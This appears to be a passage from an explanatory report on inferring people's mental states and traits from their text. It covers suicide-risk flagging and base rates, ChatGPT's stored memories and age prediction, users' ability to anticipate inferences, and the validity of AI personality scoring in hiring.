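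In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026), participants aged 13 to 18 from two groups at elevated risk let an app record their messages, searches and notes. Trained raters read 171,468 entries from 22 of them and marked 749 (0.44 percent) as related to suicide.

GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, found 86 percent of those entries. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of the others, but there were so many others that only 36 percent of its flags were right (roughly 640 of about 1,800, calculated from the published figures). A list of words and phrases adapted to teenage slang found the same share of entries, and 57 percent of its flags were right. A newer model might well do better than the list. In a younger group at lower risk, only 0.06 percent of entries concerned suicide, and the list's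 flags were right less often.

Even correctly flagged entries usually did not show that the writer was currently suicidal. Staff read all 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged among 208 participants and judged 53 percent to be related to suicide. An estimated 20 percent of these suicide-related entries were jokes or exaggeration, and others were about a friend, a past episode or an insult someone had received. Only 14.5 percent of the suicide-related entries, or about one in 13 of all flagged entries, expressed the writer's own current, active and apparently sincere suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

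The flags still carried some information. In both groups, the odds that an entry was flagged were about a third higher for teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour than for those without one. That difference is useful to researchers comparing teenagers with and without such a history, but it is little help in judging any one teenager.

### Predicting an attempt

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The outcomes were deaths by suicide and self-harm treated in hospital, which are much stronger criteria for testing predictions than an annotator's label. Most of the models used health records and registers, and only a few used text, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well a language model could predict these outcomes from someone's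 messages. The models also had access to diagnoses, past attempts and treatment histories, which a forum post rarely includes in full.

Pooled sensitivity ranged from 45 to 82 percent, depending on the outcome and the type of study, and specificity from 91 to 95 percent. Between 6 and 17 percent of the people the models flagged later harmed themselves or died by suicide. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are no better than older risk questionnaires, which many clinical guidelines advise against using for this purpose.

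Some studies report much higher precision because their samples contain a higher proportion of cases than the population does. Bittar and colleagues (2019) used language-processing software on medical records from a sample with one self-harm case for every four comparison patients. Their model found 63 percent of the cases, and 61 percent of the patients it flagged were cases. If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity in a population where 2 percent harmed themselves, about 11 percent of the people it flagged would be cases.

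Spittal and colleagues worked out what a fairly good model could achieve in different populations. They assumed one that flags people who will have the outcome ten times as often as people who will not. Applying that ratio to their yearly base rates gives these figures:

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
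| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric ward | 0.5% | 5% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric ward | 6.5% | 41% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% |

The model performs equally well in every row. Two thirds of its flags are correct in the last row only because the people in that group were already at high risk, and the hospital knew this without the model.

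### False alarms among 10,000 people

The share of flags that are right depends on three numbers:

share right = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a language model screens 10,000 people with 85 percent sensitivity and specificity, which would be good for depression and very good for suicide. A plausible base rate for depression is 5 percent. For suicide, a base rate of 0.1 percent is ten times the yearly rate that Spittal and colleagues used for the general population.

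| | 5% base rate | 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the condition or will suffer the event | 500 | 10 |
| Of these, flagged | 425 | 8 or 9 |
| Of these, missed | 75 | 1 or 2 |
| Other people flagged by mistake | 1,425 | about 1,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 23% | 0.6% |

At the lower base rate, there are about 176 false alarms for every correct flag. Specificity would have to be above 99.9 percent for half the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity.

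Whether this many false alarms is tolerable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Acting on the flags does more good than harm if the total benefit to people flagged correctly outweighs the total harm to people flagged by mistake. At a 5 percent base rate, the harm of one false alarm must be less than about 30 percent of the benefit of one correct flag. At a 0.1 percent base rate, it must be less than 0.6 percent.

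An offer of help can meet even the stricter condition. If an app shows a helpline number to 1,500 people who don't need it, most will lose a few seconds. A doctor's question about mood is more of a burden, but it is reasonable when one in four flagged patients is depressed, and the doctor's assessment then provides a second test. If that assessment were also 85 percent sensitive and specific, and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 63 percent of the people who tested positive twice would be depressed. A second language model reading the same text would help much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes. The offer also has to stay private. A notice sent to a teenager's parents or to someone's manager can do serious harm, sometimes even when it is correct. An employer who screens staff this way may also be conducting a medical examination under US law.

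Forced intervention falls far short of meeting the condition. If police visited or hospitals detained everyone flagged at the 0.1 percent base rate, they would wrongly target about 1,500 people to reach the eight or nine who were correctly flagged. Some of those wrongly targeted would never write about their feelings again. Even in the high-risk groups that Spittal and colleagues describe, a flag is at most a reason for a clinician to talk to the person.

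Withholding help because of a low score is no safer. In the studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled, more than half of the people who later died by suicide or came to hospital after harming themselves had been classed as low risk by the models. The researchers recommend that hospitals stop using risk rankings for patients who have self-harmed and instead offer all of them a needs assessment, treatment for risks that can be changed, and follow-up care.

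## What ChatGPT records and guesses about its users

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, makes judgments about its users in everyday use that affect the answers they get, whereas nobody acted on the scores from the diary and interview research. It keeps notes on users so that they don't have to repeat themselves in every conversation, and it estimates whether each user is under 18.

### What the notes contained

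*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT data of 80 people to examine "memories", OpenAI's name for the notes ChatGPT stores about its users. The data came from a larger collection described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), for which 300 people requested their ChatGPT histories under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and then donated them. The files let the researchers trace each memory to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

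Users had asked for only 84 of the memories, or 4 percent, and ChatGPT created the rest without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", so they may have missed some. In a larger sample of 12,112 memories from 766 users, Garimella found signs of a request in only 0.6 percent (*What does ChatGPT remember about you?*).

The table shows what the memories in the first study contained. The categories overlap.

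| Content | Share of the 2,050 memories | Share of the 65 users with memories |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological information | 52% | 97% |
| Personal data as the GDPR defines it | 28% | 91% |
| Specially protected data, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Health data | about 4% | 35% |

GPT-4o assigned these labels. When two of the researchers labelled 100 memories for personal data, they agreed with each other 88 percent of the time but with the model only 74 percent, so the 7 percent figure is especially uncertain. The psychological labels are more dependable, since people agreed with the model 93 percent of the time.

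"Psychological" here includes any mention of what someone wants, intends, feels, believes, knows or perceives. Nearly three quarters of these memories recorded a desire, which could be a simple preference. One memory noted that the user had not known what a Gantt chart was. Others were much more intimate, such as one about a fear of failure in major career decisions. In October 2026, a post on X said that ChatGPT was "secretly writing a psychological profile of every user". Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reproduced the post but pointed out that the study had counted stored entries, not complete profiles.

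In Garimella's sample, about 65 percent of memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. But one listed six drugs, most with doses, and another contained a database username and password. The sample also included 703 memories that identified someone other than the user, such as a child, a spouse or a former partner. These people have no way to know that the memories exist. Garimella used GPT-5 to label the memories and calls the analysis a first pass.

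### From "bands like Nirvana" to "likes Nirvana"

According to the abstract of the 80-user study, 84 percent of the memories were directly grounded in what users had written. In the paper, this measure is the share of a memory's words that also occur in the user's messages or earlier memories. Almost any long chat history contains most common words, so a false memory could score well. The figure was 47 percent when the comparison included only the message that triggered the memory.

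In a second, more informative test, Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o judge how well each user's history supported each memory. It rated 77 percent of the memories as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. Two of the researchers rated 50 of the memories themselves and mostly agreed with the model. GPT-4o rated some memories too low because the user had supplied the information in an uploaded file that it could not see.

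One weakly supported memory came from a user who wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana". ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else. Another user asked ChatGPT to change a person's occupation "to something more interesting", apparently for an invented character, and ChatGPT stored the character's new job in sustainable fashion as a memory.

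A memory with the best rating matches the conversation but may still be wrong about the user, who may have been joking or asking on a friend's behalf.

### A summary in place of a list

ChatGPT's original memory system, from April 2024, wrote separate notes during a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process began drawing on past chats in April 2025, and a new version took over in June 2026. This version combines information from many conversations and revises it over time. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail.

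Users can read and correct a summary of this profile, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may omit details that ChatGPT uses. If a user selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT refers to the information less often, but the original chat or file remains. The old list was easier to audit because each memory was a separate entry that researchers could count and trace.

OpenAI has also become less definite about how ChatGPT handles sensitive information. In 2024, it said it had taken steps to steer ChatGPT away from remembering details such as health information unless asked, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). OpenAI now says on its memory page that sensitive information can appear if users share it. But as of September 2026, it still said on another help page that it trains ChatGPT not to remember such details unprompted.

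### Notes with no criterion measure

The Decoder reports that the newest version of ChatGPT's memory system recalled facts correctly in 82.8 percent of OpenAI's tests, up from 41.5 percent for the 2024 version. It took account of users' preferences in 71.3 percent, and it succeeded in 75.1 percent of tests where the passing of time changed the right answer.

These tests measure whether ChatGPT correctly uses what people have told it. They do not compare inferred notes, such as "has a fear of failure", with independent evidence about the person, and OpenAI has no criterion measure for such a note. The note comes with no estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. It also does not show how strong the fear is compared with other people's, as a questionnaire would, or whether it is a lasting trait or one evening's worry before a job interview.

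The new system can work out from the calendar that a trip planned for July is over by August, but it can't work out that someone has stopped being afraid of failure unless the user mentions it. People may be more likely to ask a chatbot for help with a problem than to report that it has gone.

How much this matters depends on how ChatGPT uses the note. In one case described by Axios, a nurse suggested four vaccinations, and ChatGPT recommended a fifth based on lab results the user had uploaded earlier. The nurse agreed. That advice relied on a medical document, not on a guess about the user. A mistaken note about Nirvana leads to some unwelcome songs, but one about depression could be more harmful if it leads ChatGPT to treat a user's tiredness as a symptom of low mood when the cause is anaemia. The user may not realise that the note affected the answer, because the list of sources ChatGPT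 sometimes shows below an answer can be incomplete. By Kane's standards, music recommendations and health advice are separate uses that each need their own evidence.

Mistakes may also reinforce one another. Dash and colleagues suggest that old memories may influence new ones, because the overlap in wording rose sharply when they included memories from past conversations. If ChatGPT recommends grunge bands because of the Nirvana note and the user asks about one of them, the next note may seem to confirm the first.

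It is not yet clear how much stored notes change ChatGPT's answers. Garimella proposes testing this by constructing memory profiles that differ in one respect, such as a medical condition, asking the same questions with each, and comparing the answers.

### Guessing who is under 18

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. A guess about someone's age is much easier to check than a guess about their fear of failure, because everyone has a date of birth. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals that the system uses: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user discusses. The prediction is therefore only partly an inference from text, and OpenAI doesn't explain how much weight each signal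 gets. The system can classify someone as a minor even if they signed up with an adult's date of birth.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved users it judges to be under 18 into a version of ChatGPT described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version limits graphic violence, sexual and romantic role play, and content about extreme dieting, among other things, and steers students toward working through their homework instead of just getting the answers. When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, it chooses the more restricted version.

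An adult misclassified as a teenager can appeal in the account settings. Persona, an outside company, asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI states that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once Persona has verified someone's age, OpenAI stops predicting it. For everyone else, the prediction can change, so an adult may lose access to features they have used for months. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have ended up in the teen version and see the appeal as an invasion of privacy.

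OpenAI's descriptions of the system give no error rates. The best-known figure is from *The Wall Street Journal*, which reported that the system at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* repeats this figure and gives an estimate of about 100 million weekly users under 18. At that rate, about 12 million of them would get the adult version. The system may have improved since.

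The 12 percent figure doesn't measure how often the system mistakes adults for minors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the system correctly identifies 88 of them. If it also misclassifies 5 percent of the 900 adults, the teen version will have 133 users, 45 of them adults. If it misclassifies 10 percent, the teen version will have 90 adults and 88 minors.

An adult mistakenly placed in the teen version loses some content, but can notice the mistake and correct it by sending a selfie or identity document. This is a nuisance for most people and a more serious burden for those who have no suitable document or don't trust the company with their face.

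A minor whom the system mistakes for an adult does not get the protections for minors and has little reason to complain. Parents cannot fix the error themselves because, according to OpenAI, only the teenager can verify the age on the account. Appeals therefore reveal many of the misjudged adults but few of the misjudged minors, so OpenAI would need a separate sample of people with known ages to measure how often each group is misjudged.

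The difference in harm is a good reason to choose the restricted version when a user's age is in doubt, but even a correct age prediction only helps teenagers if that version's protections work. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers used more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play. But when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, the parent received no alert.

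### Whether people can see an inference coming

Users could protect themselves by leaving out revealing details, but only if they knew which details those were. Most participants in *AI Never Forgets*, a study of ChatGPT's memory feature, were unpleasantly surprised by what it had remembered about them.

The survey for *Beyond PII* tested whether people can predict what a language model will infer from a text. Each of its 240 American participants read four comments from SynthPAI, the collection of invented Reddit-style comments. For each comment, they rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes, such as age or occupation. Only one attribute was inferable from each comment, though the participants did not know this. They rated that attribute "likely" or "very likely" 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for choosing at random among the five possible answers.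 They did best on location (67 percent) and worst on occupation (21 percent). Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

A second score also gave credit for recognising which attributes a model could not infer. The participants averaged 0.58, which the researchers compare with 0.40 for random answers. But someone who answered "unlikely" to every question would have scored 0.50, only slightly less than the participants.

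The researchers then told participants which attribute could be inferred and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Their rewrites prevented a model from inferring the attribute in 28 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for ChatGPT's rewrites. Rescriber, a tool that finds and removes personal information, succeeded in 24 percent of cases when it replaced words with placeholders and 12 percent when it used vaguer ones. The Rescriber figures count only the comments in which it found something to change.

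One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch wandering the "ornate halls" of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the halls, and the model still guessed Munich. A participant's rewrite, which described an executed man at a "local ghost story spot", prevented that guess. In another case, a participant changed a taxi driver's remark about "driving them around" to giving people rides, which still hinted at the driver's occupation.

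This was typical of paraphrases. The researchers examined 124 of the participants' rewrites. Of those that used paraphrasing, 37 percent worked, compared with 63 percent of those that deleted something and 67 percent of those that made a detail more general. The researchers chose similar numbers of successful and failed rewrites for this sample, so these percentages are useful for comparing strategies but overstate how often each one works.

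A rewrite can fail to hide a trait even when no clue remains. After Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", the model still guessed that the writer was married, on the grounds that people with families are often of marrying age.

The researchers also told participants which attribute to hide, an advantage ordinary users lack. If people rewrote only the comments they had recognized as risky, and succeeded with 28 percent of those, they would protect about 13 percent of all the comments.

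Software could suggest safer wording before a user sends a message, much as automated anonymisation does for forum posts. Dash and colleagues built such a tool, which turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 messages, the researchers judged nearly all the new versions more private, and about nine in ten still got a useful answer. But they did not test whether ChatGPT would store less about the user. It may still record traits that a message only implies, as it did when it recorded a user's musical taste from the request for bands like Nirvana.

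## Personality scores from job applicants' answers

Job applicants know that someone will judge their answers and choose their words accordingly, whereas most people who ask ChatGPT for music don't expect it to draw conclusions about them. Some companies sell software to judge applicants' answers. Talent Select AI, for example, infers personality and motivation from the words in interview transcripts, according to SHRM's *Employers Fear Using AI Candidate Assessments*.

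A score that agrees well with a personality questionnaire may still be useless to an employer. For a warehouse hiring forklift drivers, a conscientiousness score is useful only if it predicts who will drive safely and turn up on time in that warehouse, and adds information that the application form and interview don't provide. It also has to work for applicants, who, unlike most research participants, stand to gain from a high score and describe themselves as the kind of person who gets the job.

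### What questionnaires and interviews predict

Employers already have other ways to choose applicants, and psychologists have studied for decades how well each predicts job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined that research in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* and concluded that the correlations were considerably lower than earlier reviews had claimed. If an employer has used a test to hire people, a study of its staff misses the low scorers, which weakens the correlation, so reviewers adjust it upwards. But about 80 percent of the studies had tested existing employees hired in other ways, and for those studies the usual adjustment was far too large.

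The table gives the estimates from a follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). These estimates are correlations with job performance, adjusted for errors in the performance ratings, so the raw correlations are lower. The last column shows how much the validity varies between workplaces.

| Method | Estimate from 1998 | New estimate | Level that about 90% of settings exceed |
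|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire about behaviour at work | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| General conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| General extraversion questionnaire | – | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| General openness questionnaire | – | 0.06 | −0.03 |

In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same job-related questions, and interviewers score the answers against a fixed guide. Sackett and colleagues found that structured interviews had the highest average validity of all the methods they reviewed. They also note that methods tied to a particular job generally predict job performance better than measures of broad traits.

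If software that extracts broad traits from interview answers reproduced a general conscientiousness questionnaire perfectly, its scores would still correlate with job performance at only about 0.21. If its scores correlated with the questionnaire at 0.48, and predicted performance only through what the two had in common, their correlation with performance would be 0.48 × 0.21, or about 0.10. The software could do better by picking up something else that matters at work, such as clear expression, but then the employer would be selecting for clear expression and calling it conscientiousness.

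Sackett and colleagues write that many readers asked how the older methods compare with automated scoring of video interviews and essays. In 2023, there was too little research on the new methods to say.

### What a validity of 0.2 buys

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and 50 of them would perform better than the typical applicant. If the employer hired at random, about 10 of the 20 new employees would come from the better half. The table shows what happens if the employer instead hires the 20 applicants with the highest scores, assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves.

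| Validity of the score | Hired from the better half | Rejected from the better half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (names from a hat) | 10 | 40 |
| 0.10 | 11 | 39 |
| 0.20 | 12 | 38 |
| 0.42 | 15 | 35 |

With a validity of 0.2, the employer gets two more good employees than it would by lottery. The people hired perform, on average, 0.28 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants. A company that hires thousands of people a year may find this well worth the price of the software. The score means much less for an individual applicant, because nearly half of the 80 people rejected would have performed better than the typical applicant.

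The gain shrinks if the employer already uses another method. When two scores have validities r₁ and r₂ and correlate with each other at a, the best weighted combination has a validity of

√((r₁² + r₂² − 2 × a × r₁ × r₂) / (1 − a²))

Suppose structured interview ratings have a validity of 0.42 and a personality score has a validity of 0.20. If the two are uncorrelated, combining them gives a validity of 0.47. If they correlate at 0.3, the combined validity is only 0.43, and at about 0.48 the personality score adds nothing. A personality score computed from the same answers the interviewers rated will probably correlate substantially with their ratings.

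### Agreeing with readers and agreeing with applicants

Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared several methods of scoring personality from a large collection of answers to open-ended questions. Zero-shot scores agreed least with self-reports. Agreement rose as the researchers used more advanced models and adapted them more closely to the task, and fine-tuned models agreed most. All the methods, including zero-shot scoring, showed some evidence of validity.

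When the researchers trained models to predict direct ratings of the answers themselves, the correlation averaged 0.83. That is far higher than most correlations between language-model scores and self-reports, but it measures something different. Raters and models both judge only the text of an answer, so a correlation of 0.83 shows that software can do much of the raters' work. Applicants who fill in a questionnaire draw on years of memories that the answer never mentions, so agreement with self-reports shows how much of an applicant's self-image the answer reveals.

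In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) recorded mock video interviews with 1,073 students and online workers, and used software to measure their words, tone of voice and facial movements. They trained some models to predict how interviewees had rated their own personalities, and others to predict ratings by people who had watched the videos. They then tested each model on interviews with different questions. On average, predictions of observers' ratings correlated with the actual ratings at 0.37, compared with only 0.07 for predictions of self-ratings.

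The observers' ratings also differed from the interviewees' self-ratings. The two correlated at 0.33 for extraversion but at 0.09 for conscientiousness, the trait employers have most reason to care about. If a model's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.83 with these observers' ratings, and the model had no other information about the interviewees, its scores would correlate with self-ratings at about 0.07 (0.83 × 0.09).

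Observers' ratings can be at least as good a guide as applicants' own, because people flatter themselves on traits like conscientiousness and employers want to predict behaviour that other people will see. But a model trained on observers' ratings also learns their prejudices. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have worked so well on new questions partly because observers share stereotypes about appearance.

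### Why the question matters

In the study by Chawota and colleagues, questions written to bring out a particular trait worked better than general ones. People gave more information relevant to the trait, and answers with more of this information produced scores closer to the self-reports. For example, "Tell me about yourself" may get an applicant's job history, while "Describe a long-term project that you managed" makes the applicant explain how they kept to a schedule or why they didn't. Similarly, the chatbot that Peters and colleagues instructed to probe for personality worked better than one that simply helped its users.

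A good question helps only if people answer it at some length. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues had a chatbot ask 130 American students and 88 working adults 15 questions from a structured interview, three for each of the Big Five traits. They typed an average of 48 words per answer. When human interviewers in Switzerland conducted the original interviews with 203 working adults, the answers averaged 166 words, even though the interviewers had asked for brief ones.

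Several other differences confound the comparison between chatbots and human interviewers. Speech contains filler words, typing is slower, and the Swiss participants were practising for real applications and expected feedback. The chatbot would repeat a question but not rephrase it, and it never asked for more detail because the researchers wanted it to follow the same strict script as the human interviewers. Still, three 48-word answers provide fewer than 150 words aimed at each trait.

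Human raters scored the chatbot answers using a written guide, and their scores correlated only weakly with self-reports. For conscientiousness, the correlation was 0.35 among the students and practically zero among the working adults. For agreeableness, it was 0.29 among the students and 0.36 among the working adults.

Scores from Meta's Llama 3.1, which got the same guide but no scored examples, agreed with the human raters' scores at 0.68 for students and 0.73 for working adults. An equation trained on the raters' scores, using numbers from a smaller, older language model, reached 0.55 and 0.66. Zero-shot scoring may have done better here than in the earlier finding, where it did worst, because Sylvara and colleagues had only a few hundred people to train on and tested agreement with raters who had followed the same instructions as Llama. Zero-shot scoring apparently works well for applying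 a clear guide, but this doesn't mean it can predict how applicants see themselves.

Short answers may also make it harder to tell the traits apart. In the chatbot interviews, the scoring method affected the results more than the trait did, so a person who scored high on one trait tended to score high on the others. *Assessing Personality through a Chatbot-based Structured Interview* (Liu, 2023) found that models distinguished the traits poorly when they scored each one from all of a person's answers, and much better when they used only the answers to questions about that trait. However, the evidence for the reliability of the models that used only those answers, and for their agreement with other measures, was more mixed.

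### Three tests of the scores

The next table compares four projects on the standards that matter most in hiring. The figures for Hickman and colleagues come from the models trained on observers' ratings.

| | Reliability | Discriminant validity | Prediction of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan, Sun and colleagues (2023), 1,444 students, chatbot | Acceptable overall | Relatively poor | Low, for grades and adjustment to college |
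| Hickman and colleagues, video | 0.50 on average between two interviews | Positive but modest | Some small correlations with grades and test scores; no measure of job performance |
| Sylvara and colleagues, 218 people, chatbot | No second interview | Poor | Some for helping colleagues, none for job performance beyond questionnaires |
| Liu, 1,043 employees and 74 managers, chatbot | Good or mixed, depending on the text used | Poor or much better, depending on the text used | Practically none to low, for supervisors' ratings |

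In *How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?*, students talked to a chatbot for 20 to 30 minutes and filled in a 300-item questionnaire. The chatbot's scores correlated with the matching questionnaire scores at 0.48 on average. However, its scores for different traits also correlated with one another, at 0.35, so five such scores would give an employer much less than five separate pieces of information.

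Reliability in the video interviews varied greatly by trait. When 99 students answered the same questions twice, usually about two weeks apart, their two scores correlated at 0.70 for extraversion and 0.65 for conscientiousness, but only 0.23 for emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism). If an employer interviewed 100 people and shortlisted the 20 with the highest conscientiousness scores, a reliability of 0.65 means that only about 11 of those 20 would make the shortlist again if everyone repeated the interview. For emotional stability, the second interview would put two applicants in the same order as the first only 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

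General-purpose language models have not clearly solved this problem. Zhang, Koutsoumpis and Oostrom (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simulated video-interview answers in *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?* The two models rivalled software built to assess personality, but their performance was uneven and their reliability low. Newer models might do better, but they can't stop an applicant's answers from varying between interviews.

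Most of these projects also measured outcomes only indirectly related to job performance. Fan and colleagues used official grades and ratings by other students. In the video study, conscientiousness scores had correlations of 0.09 to 0.21 with high-school grades. Conscientious students tend to get better grades, so this supports interpreting the scores as measures of conscientiousness, but good students are not always good employees.

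Among the working adults in Sylvara and colleagues' study, Llama's agreeableness score explained a further 8 percent of the variation in how often people said they helped colleagues and did other things beyond their duties, on top of what self-reported agreeableness explained. Neither scoring method improved the prediction of job performance, which people rated themselves with three questions. But *Beyond Scales and Essays*, a study of 189 people, found that chatbot scores improved the prediction of perceived job performance beyond questionnaires and short essays.

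Some of these gains will be due to chance. Sylvara and colleagues ran 120 tests, one for each combination of five traits, six outcomes, two groups of people and two ways of scoring. About six would be significant by chance alone, and about 20 were. Seven of those concerned helping coworkers, so that result is the most credible, but any single figure may not replicate in another sample.

Liu's study is the most relevant to employers because it compared the models' scores with supervisors' ratings of managers' performance. When the models used all of a manager's answers, their scores had practically no correlation with the ratings. When they scored each trait from only the answers about it, the correlation was low. With 74 managers, a correlation of zero is compatible with a true value as high as 0.23. The study therefore can't rule out that the scores predict performance about as well as a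 conscientiousness questionnaire does, though it gives no reason to think they do.

Juji, the company whose platform ran the chatbot for Fan and colleagues, announced that the scores predicted real-world performance "on par or better than traditional assessment", but the study's abstract describes their criterion-related validity as low. Both statements can be true if the questionnaire also predicted performance poorly.

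### Applicants who try to look good

Employers have long worried about faked questionnaires, because anyone can tick "strongly agree" beside "I am always prepared". Inventing a convincing story about a project takes more effort. Hickman and colleagues note that interviews seem harder to fake than questionnaires, but that nobody knew whether this held for automated interviews. Their volunteers were not competing for a job, though many students rehearsed or re-recorded their answers. Fan and colleagues studied a chatbot, and one co-author later told Medical Xpress (2023) that the chatbot's susceptibility to faking and its fairness to minority groups still needed research.

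Applicants could easily fake the clues that the video models used. In all three samples, the conscientiousness model gave higher scores to people who spoke more words and used a larger share of words longer than six letters, and lower scores to those who often said things like "OK" and "yes". Agreeableness scores rose with phrases containing "help", and the word stem "creativ" was among the strongest signs of openness in two samples. These clues may work well while applicants are unaware of them, but once a careers website publishes the list, high scores will mostly go to people who have read it.

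Applicants no longer need the list, because a chatbot can write the answer for them. Asked for a professional answer about managing a project, a chatbot will usually write a long, fluent one full of long words, which is what the conscientiousness models rewarded. Hickman and colleagues did their study before ChatGPT existed, and even then they had to exclude two people who read their answers from a website. Sylvara and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks or gave irrelevant or careless answers, but a polished answer pasted from a chatbot would be neither irrelevant nor careless.

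Suppose that 30 people in the invented pool of 100 applicants submit answers written entirely by AI, which score one standard deviation higher on average but contain no information about the applicant. Suppose also that the score has a validity of 0.2 for people who write their own answers. If the 30 are as good at the job as everyone else, they will take about 12 of the 20 places. Those hired will be on average 0.13 standard deviations better at the job than the whole pool, down from 0.28 without the AI answers. About 11 of the 20 will come from the better half of the pool, compared with 10 in a lottery. The honest applicants lose most, because their share of the jobs falls from 70 percent to less than 40 percent.

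Using a chatbot to polish an answer is less harmful than using it to invent one. If an applicant describes a real project and the chatbot only corrects the grammar, the answer still describes what happened, which may be more informative than the wording. The correction could even make the score fairer for someone writing in a second language. But an employer who sees only the final text can't easily tell whether the chatbot corrected the grammar or invented the project.

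A live interview makes it harder to use a prepared text, and follow-up questions can test whether the applicant knows the details. But any change of format may also change how valid the scores are, so the employer needs new evidence for the new format. Ideally, the employer would score real applicants who could use their usual tools, then have supervisors rate those hired some months later. Even this test would be incomplete, because employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

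### What a vendor should be able to show

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the American professional body for psychologists who study work, publishes the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, whose current edition dates from 2018. In its statement on artificial intelligence, SIOP (2024) confirms that the *Principles* apply to every method of choosing staff, including those that use AI. The same professional standards therefore apply to a vendor that calls its product a conversation rather than a test, and US employment law imposes separate duties.

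Under the *Principles*, an employer starts validation by analysing what the job requires, and uses a trait only if it is relevant to that work. Several kinds of evidence can then support the score, as in the broader *Standards* for psychological tests. The *Principles* do not define fairness as equal average scores across groups, so a vendor that reports equal averages has not yet shown that the scores are equally accurate for each group.

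In January 2023, SIOP added recommendations specifically for AI-based assessments. As summarised by Holistic AI, a company that audits such systems, they ask that scores:

- accurately predict job performance or another relevant outcome
- stay consistent when the same person takes the assessment again
- measure characteristics related to the job
- be fair and unbiased.

Hickman and colleagues say that, to meet the *Principles* and the *Standards*, a vendor should disclose whether it trained the model on self-reports, observers' ratings or something else, and which interview questions it used. If clients may write their own questions, the vendor needs evidence that the scores remain valid when the questions change. If it adjusts the model for a particular employer, the adjusted model is a new test and needs its own validation. SIOP's *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video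 Interview Personality Assessments* advises employers to proceed cautiously, because the evidence is mixed and the study did not test whether the scores disadvantage any group.

Published figures are often hard to judge without details of how they were obtained. HireVue, which sells automated interviews, reports correlations of 0.55 to 0.74 with trained evaluators and 0.25 to 0.49 with "various job-related outcomes". A correlation of 0.49 would beat the average structured interview. But these assessments score competencies rather than personality, and an employer would need to know which outcomes and jobs the figures refer to, whether HireVue adjusted them for errors in the performance ratings, and whether the people tested were applicants. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* describes models built on real applicants' interviews and checked against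 employers' own performance records. Such a study provides much better evidence for hiring than agreement with a questionnaire, but its results for competencies can't be applied to personality scores.

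## US law on validating employment tests

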